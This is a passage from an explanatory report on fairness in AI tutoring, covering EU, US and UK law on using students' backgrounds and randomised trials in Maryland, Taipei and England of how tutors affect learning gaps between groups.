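Anxiety was the easiest trait to recover in the dialogue experiment, but a tutor in the EU may not be allowed to infer it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition in education institutions among the practices banned since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. A tutor that used such data to detect anxiety would probably break the law, but one that relied only on the words a student wrote appears to fall outside the ban.

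### United States

American law treats measuring differences between racial groups very differently from acting on a student's race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include public schools and most universities. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions. The demanding test it applied to admissions, strict scrutiny, would also apply to a public school whose tutor gave some students more hints because of their race, and the school would very probably fail it. Mastery thresholds that differed by race, or a floor that directed help to individual students by race, would face the same difficulty. A rule that helps everyone with low mastery or low family income doesn't classify students by race.

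Schools have much more freedom to collect statistics on race than to use race in decisions about individual students. The Supreme Court rejected assigning students to schools by race in *Parents Involved* (2007), but Justice Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, wrote that schools could still track enrolment and performance by race. Federal law also requires states to report test results by race, disability, economic disadvantage and English-learner status. An audit that compares groups therefore has strong legal support. The law is less clear about a model that is trained under a racial constraint but never receives a student's race when it makes a decision.

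A tutor can also apply the same rule to everyone and still produce worse results for one group, which American lawyers call disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court decided that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. An executive order of April 2025 told the agencies to make this enforcement a low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. If students of one race learn less from a tutor, they therefore have little federal protection unless they can show intentional discrimination, though some state laws go further.

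Federal law sometimes requires schools to treat students differently. They have to accommodate disabled students and take appropriate action to overcome language barriers. A tutor that offers an English learner a translation is consistent with that duty, but one that sets easier mathematics because of the student's first language may not be.

Privacy law affects which labels an auditor can obtain. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, a school can share records with a software company without parents' consent if the company performs a service for the school and the school controls how the company uses the records. Separate rules restrict who may learn that a named student qualifies for free meals. Schools need parents' written consent before requiring students to reveal family income in a survey funded by the Education Department. Online services generally need parental consent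 to collect personal data from children under 13.

### United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 protects characteristics such as race, sex, disability and religion, but not family income. It prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts one protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If an AI tutor consistently ended practice too early for one ethnic group, the school might have to justify using it. Schools also have to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students and consider how their decisions affect equality.

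The UK's Equality Act 2010 allows more help aimed at a racial group than American law does. It permits "positive action", meaning proportionate steps to overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic. The Department for Education's guidance for schools gives catch-up classes for Roma children as an example. An AI tutor could lawfully offer extra help to such a group if the school had evidence of the disadvantage and the help was proportionate.

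The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, but not to make decisions about a particular person. A school could therefore audit its tutor by ethnicity under this provision, but it would need another legal basis to use the data to decide which students get extra help.

Official product standards add little about group differences. In January 2025, the Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI in schools, which it revised a year later. They include testing products with a diverse and realistic range of users, but set no limit on how far results may differ between groups.

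### Privacy and the need to measure

The privacy objection to fairness audits is that a database of children's ethnicity, disabilities and family income can leak, and that a school or company may later use it for other purposes. Having the tutor infer a student's background is more troubling in one respect, because it creates a record that the family may have chosen not to provide. When the EU was considering Article 4a, its data protection bodies recommended that audits use sensitive data only when strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text includes both requirements.

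Leaving background unrecorded doesn't stop it from affecting a tutor. Names and writing style can still change a language model's responses, and a learner model can still make larger errors for one group. Without labels, nobody can tell whether this is happening or whether a correction has worked. The EU accepted this argument in the Omnibus, which describes bias detection and correction as "a substantial public interest". Participants in an AEQUITAS workshop on the Canary Islands data considered sensitive characteristics necessary for detecting bias but potentially discriminatory if misused.

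The reply justifies collecting enough data for an audit, but not keeping a permanent record of every student's background. A paired test doesn't require data on real students' backgrounds, so a developer in the EU might struggle to show that using real data on ethnicity was strictly necessary to check how a tutor words its explanations. The same reasoning doesn't apply to errors in a learner model, because those depend on how real students answer.

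An audit may need background data from only a sample of students. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, 500 students from each of two groups are enough to estimate the gap between them to within about 2.5 points. An auditor could therefore check a tutor with a million users by collecting the backgrounds of 1,000 of them, then delete that data afterwards. The sample would have to be representative, which is difficult if families are free to refuse. In the Canary Islands, the families who didn't reply may have been those whose children most needed the audit.

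## Learning outcomes by student background

Once researchers know students' backgrounds, they can check whether a tutor changes the gap in learning between groups. The most reliable way is a randomised trial, which assigns the tutor to students or classes by lottery. Trials usually report effects in standard deviations (SD) of the exam score or grade. A gain of 0.15 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 SD to about the 36th.

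### A course tutor at the University of Maryland

In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a tutor that the University of Maryland was preparing to give to all 40,000 of its students (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used course materials selected by the instructor to answer questions. Instructors could set it to explain things directly or to guide students towards an answer. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates in subjects from mathematics and biology to English. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the tutor to their classes (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

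Final grades were lower in the classes with the tutor. The difference was 0.37 SD when the researchers compared only sections of the same course, and 0.29 SD across all courses, including those they had paired with a similar course. The second estimate had a *p*-value below 0.10 but apparently not below 0.05, which implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.6 SD to no effect or a very small gain. The interval is wide for such a large trial because the lottery assigned 30 instructors, not 2,379 individual students. If a few of the instructors with the tutor happened to mark more strictly, all their students' grades would be lower.

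Students in the tutor classes also did less of the ordinary coursework. Compared with students in other sections of the same course, they were active on the course website on fewer days (0.51 SD), and their recorded participation in activities such as discussions, quizzes and assignments was 0.90 SD lower. Some of the difference in website activity may be harmless, since a student can ask the tutor for a deadline instead of looking it up. Missed quizzes and assignments are more concerning because they can lower a grade directly. Students who used the tutor were also more likely than their classmates to report asking the instructor fewer questions.

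About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. A tutor used in this way may replace effort students would otherwise make. Short laboratory experiments can miss this because their participants have no lectures or weekly assignments to neglect. In one such trial with 334 university students, access to an AI tutor raised scores on an economics test by 0.23 SD, according to 190researchblog's summary, *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*.

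### How firm the result for first-generation students is

First-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, more often start behind. Their estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large as that of other students. None of Kizilcec and Lee's three patterns fits this estimate, because all three assume that both groups gain.

This result held both in the full sample and among sections of the same course, although the second set of students is part of the first, so these are not independent confirmations. First-generation students also sat in the same classes as other students, so a strict marker would have lowered both groups' grades and left the difference between them largely unchanged.

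But differences between groups are harder to estimate than overall effects. If half the students in a trial get a tutor and *N* is the total number of students, the standard errors, in SD, are approximately:

- overall effect: √(4/*N*)
- difference between the effects on two groups: √(4/*n*₁ + 4/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups

With two groups of equal size, the standard error of the difference in effect between them is twice that of the overall effect. A trial therefore needs four times as many students to detect a difference in effect between the groups as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

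Suppose one in five of the Maryland students was first-generation, and the losses were 0.48 SD for them and 0.24 SD for the others, an average of 0.29 SD. The formula would then give a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.44 SD for the difference of 0.24 SD. This is close to a best case, because it assumes the tutor had the same effect in every class. If the tutor did more harm in some courses, and first-generation students were concentrated in them, the interval would be wider and could easily include zero.

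A team that compares students on ten unrelated characteristics has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level even if none is real. Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe the evidence for differences between groups as generally limited, except for first-generation students. The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, reports larger estimated losses for first-generation students, but the paper's conclusion refers more cautiously to a "potentially differential impact" across groups. The result is a good reason to check outcomes for first-generation students in the next trial, but it does not show that AI tutors in general widen the gap between them and other students.

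### Adaptive exercises in Taipei

The trial by Chung and colleagues had a better outcome, but it tested the value of adapting exercises to the student, not of having a chatbot. All students in the Python course had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which also ran on GPT-4o and withheld answers until a student had made an effort. Each student was randomly assigned either exercises in a fixed order from easy to hard or exercises that adapted to the student.

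Among the 770 students in the analysis, those whose exercises had adapted to them scored 0.150 SD higher on average on a written exam without digital devices (95% interval 0.02 to 0.28). The lottery assigned individual students, so this estimate is more precise than Maryland's despite the smaller sample. The analysis left out 277 of the 1,047 students who took part, including those who dropped out or whom the researchers suspected of cheating. Similar numbers left under both versions, so the comparison is probably valid for those who stayed. It provides little evidence about students who gave up, and schools may most want to help those students.

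The tutor adapted to how each student worked. A language model counted serious attempts by comparing successive versions of a student's code, ignoring corrections to spacing or spelling. The learner model used these counts to estimate the student's starting level, speed of improvement and eventual ceiling. The tutoring policy then simulated many possible sequences of exercises and gave the student the first exercise from the best sequence.

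A separate rule required each student to complete at least two "very hard", two "hard" and two "medium" exercises in every module, so the policy could not give a weak student only easy problems. The rule applied to everyone, so it needed no background data. Because both versions of the course included it, the trial cannot show how much it contributed.

Students with adaptive exercises completed no more problems than the others, but they had more productive conversations with the chatbot. In a statistical analysis, more time and more attempts accounted for almost all of the gain, though Chung and colleagues caution that other differences between students could explain part of this. An earlier pilot with only 28 students provided weak evidence that giving everyone harder problems would have been a mistake, because they helped only students who already knew some Python.

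#### Beginners and less selective schools

Chung and colleagues also grouped students by Python experience and by how selective their school was. The table gives their estimates, with approximate intervals calculated from the published *p*-values.

| Students | Effect of adaptive exercises (SD) | *p*-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
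| Some Python experience | 0.008 | 0.941 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 | 0.045 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 | 0.752 | −0.20 to 0.28 |

Beginners clearly gained, and the best estimate for experienced students is close to zero. The table doesn't show that the tutor narrowed the gap between them, however, because the interval for experienced students includes gains as large as the beginners' estimate. The two effects differ by 0.21 SD, with an interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.48. The effects for the two types of school differ by 0.13 SD, with an interval of about −0.16 to 0.43.

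Chung and colleagues report that direct tests of these differences gave consistent results. They conclude that adaptive exercises can bring gains without widening inequality and "may even help bridge the gap" between advantaged and disadvantaged students. The cautious wording is appropriate because, although the estimates lean towards a narrower gap, a trial would need about 3,100 students, four times as many as this one, to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 SD between two groups of equal size.

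### Why prior attainment is not background

Even if the result for beginners were certain, it would not measure the change in the gap between richer and poorer students. Suppose 60% of the poorer students and 50% of the richer students in a course are beginners, and that gains depend only on experience, as in the table. Poorer students would then gain 0.13 SD on average and richer students 0.11 SD. The 0.21 SD difference in gains between beginners and experienced students would narrow the gap by only 0.02 SD.

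The gap could also widen. If poorer beginners gained 0.15 and richer beginners 0.29, beginners as a whole would still gain about 0.21, but the average gain overall would be 0.09 for poorer students and 0.15 for richer ones. This might happen if the richer beginners had a quiet place to practise. A researcher who grouped students only by prior experience would see the same encouraging result in both cases.

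School selectivity is also an imperfect proxy for family background. Taiwanese high schools admit students largely on a national exam, so comparing schools is mainly another way of comparing prior attainment. Richer students may do better on that exam, but selective and less selective schools both have some rich and some poor students. The baseline survey in Taipei recorded parents' education, which is a closer measure of family background, but the main results don't divide students by it.

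The Maryland trial is directly relevant to student background because it looked at first-generation status, but its estimate is uncertain. The Taipei trial provides firmer evidence about beginners, though the gap it studied may have little to do with family background.

### How unequal use can widen a gap

In one study cited by the National Student Support Accelerator (2026), a tutoring research centre at Stanford University, 40–47% of students never logged in to their AI tutor. Stanford SCALE's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* reports that most children don't keep using such tutors long enough to benefit.

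Lower use of a tutor by the group that is already behind increases inequality. Suppose regular use adds ten points to any student's score, and that richer students average 70 and poorer students 50. If 60% of the richer students use it regularly but only 30% of the poorer ones do, the averages rise by six points and three points. The gap grows from 20 to 23 points, although the tutor treats all its users identically. A paired test would not detect this, because it compares responses to students who have already asked for help. A floor on average learning would detect it if the average included every enrolled student, even those who never logged in.

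Using an AI tutor more is an advantage only if the tutor helps. In the Maryland trial, Hispanic students were more likely than White students to use the tutor, and students with better high-school grades generally used it less than those with the weakest grades, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. Grades fell in the classes with the tutor, so heavier use could have left students who were already behind worse off. A company might still present these usage figures as evidence that its product reaches the students who need it most.

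A group may therefore lose more from a harmful tutor because it uses the tutor more or because the same amount of use harms it more. Limiting access would address the first cause, and changing the teaching would address the second. The Maryland tutor may also have affected students who never used it, for example if fewer questions from classmates led to fewer explanations in class. That would make it hard to separate the two causes by comparing users with non-users.

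Students' circumstances also affect how much they use a tutor. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested one in an introductory marketing course and found that students without jobs and those who attended in person used it more. The trial found no significant effect on performance, interest or confidence, but if the tutor had raised scores, students with jobs might have gained least. Such patterns may not hold elsewhere, because most earlier research on who uses AI tutors covered only a few courses at one institution, often in science or technology, according to *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026).

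The design of a tutor can reduce these differences. Barshay describes Goblins, a mathematics tutor available to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona in 2025–26. Students could speak to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish or six other languages. It appeared to engage some English learners and disabled students who are often hard to reach. Only 6% of all students used it for half an hour a week or more, but half solved at least two problems a week. That half scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who did less. This was not a randomised trial, so the more active students may have been more motivated.

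Chatbots can also contact students instead of waiting for them to ask for help. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues) randomly assigned students in large university courses to receive messages from a chatbot that did not use generative AI. The messages raised final grades and increased the use of support such as tutoring, and the effects were generally consistent across students. Because the chatbot sent only reminders and encouragement, the study is evidence about getting students to work, not about AI teaching.

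### The British plan for disadvantaged pupils

The British government hopes that AI tutors will narrow the attainment gap between disadvantaged pupils and others. According to its *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, one in four disadvantaged pupils in England achieves at least a grade 5 in both English and mathematics at GCSE, the exams taken at about 16, compared with more than half of other pupils. The government plans to develop the AI tutors with teachers and make them available to schools by the end of 2027, as a substitute for the private tutors that richer families can afford.

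The tools could support 450,000 pupils a year. Schools Week reports that this figure counts pupils aged roughly 13 to 16 who receive free school meals. It is not a forecast of how many will use a tutor or learn more from it. If 40–47% never logged in, as in the study cited by the National Student Support Accelerator, 180,000 to 212,000 of these pupils would get no benefit. The effect on the gap would also depend on whether schools gave the tutors to all pupils or only to disadvantaged ones. An effective tutor available to everyone could still widen the gap if disadvantaged pupils used it less than others.

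The government invited companies to bid to develop AI tutoring tools, and planned for up to eight companies to begin testing them in schools in summer 2026. The invitation, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, requires bidders to show how their products will support disadvantaged pupils. This is weaker than a fairness constraint, but could become one if the government specified an outcome, such as a minimum average gain for pupils on free school meals. The Department for Education has also promised to test robustly whether the tools work for the most disadvantaged pupils. In *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026), experts said that evidence on AI tutoring was still "in its infancy".

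*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 1 December 2026) reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026), which appears to cover the same study, reports that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. The study mainly compares AI with human tutors, so it doesn't show whether AI would narrow the gap between richer and poorer pupils.

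A separate Cambridge trial had similar results for human tutors. Ennion and McLellan randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at an English college to a human tutor, an AI tutor or internet search while they worked on difficult mathematics problems (Downes, 2026, *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*). The AI tutor came from Khan Academy, students had two 20-minute rounds of problems, and the researchers analysed answers from 149 of them, according to a Xinhua report republished by 东方财富网 (*研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, 2026). The AI tutor may have helped students keep trying, but human tutors were better at helping them master the problems and at reducing stress.

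AI supervised by human tutors has also matched human tutors in a trial in England. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes an experiment on Eedi in which 165 students aged 13 to 15 received help from a human tutor, Google's LearnLM model or prewritten hints. The supervising tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with little or no editing. Students solved 66% of problems on the next, harder topic after help from LearnLM, 61% after help from a human and 56% after hints. If a quarter of the students were eligible for free school meals, any estimate for poorer students would be based on about 40 of them.

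Many disadvantaged pupils would realistically have no tutor without an AI one, so an AI tutor could be worse than a human tutor and still narrow the gap with pupils who have private tuition. It could also leave pupils worse off than having no tutor, as the Maryland results show, although that trial involved university students, many of whom used the tutor to get answers. The government's tests would therefore need to compare pupils who have the tool with pupils who continue as before, and report results separately for pupils on free school meals.

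### Testing a fairness constraint

The Maryland trial randomised access to a tutor, the Taipei trial randomised how the tutor chose exercises, and the English trials randomised the source of help. None of them randomised a fairness constraint, so they can show whether a particular tutor changed a gap, but not whether a rule limiting that gap would have improved learning.

A direct test would give some students a tutor with a floor for each group, and others the same tutor without the floor. Both versions should provide the same total help, since otherwise a gain could come from extra teaching rather than from the floor. Researchers would need to choose the groups before seeing any results, include students who never logged in when analysing the results, and measure learning with an exam taken without the tutor.

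The trial would need about 12,500 students to have an 80% chance of detecting that the constraint narrowed a gap by 0.1 SD if the two groups were the same size, or about 19,600 if only one student in five belonged to the disadvantaged group. Reliable earlier test scores for each student would reduce these numbers, while randomising whole classes instead of individual students would usually increase them. A single school could not supply enough students, but a programme intended to reach 450,000 pupils a year could.
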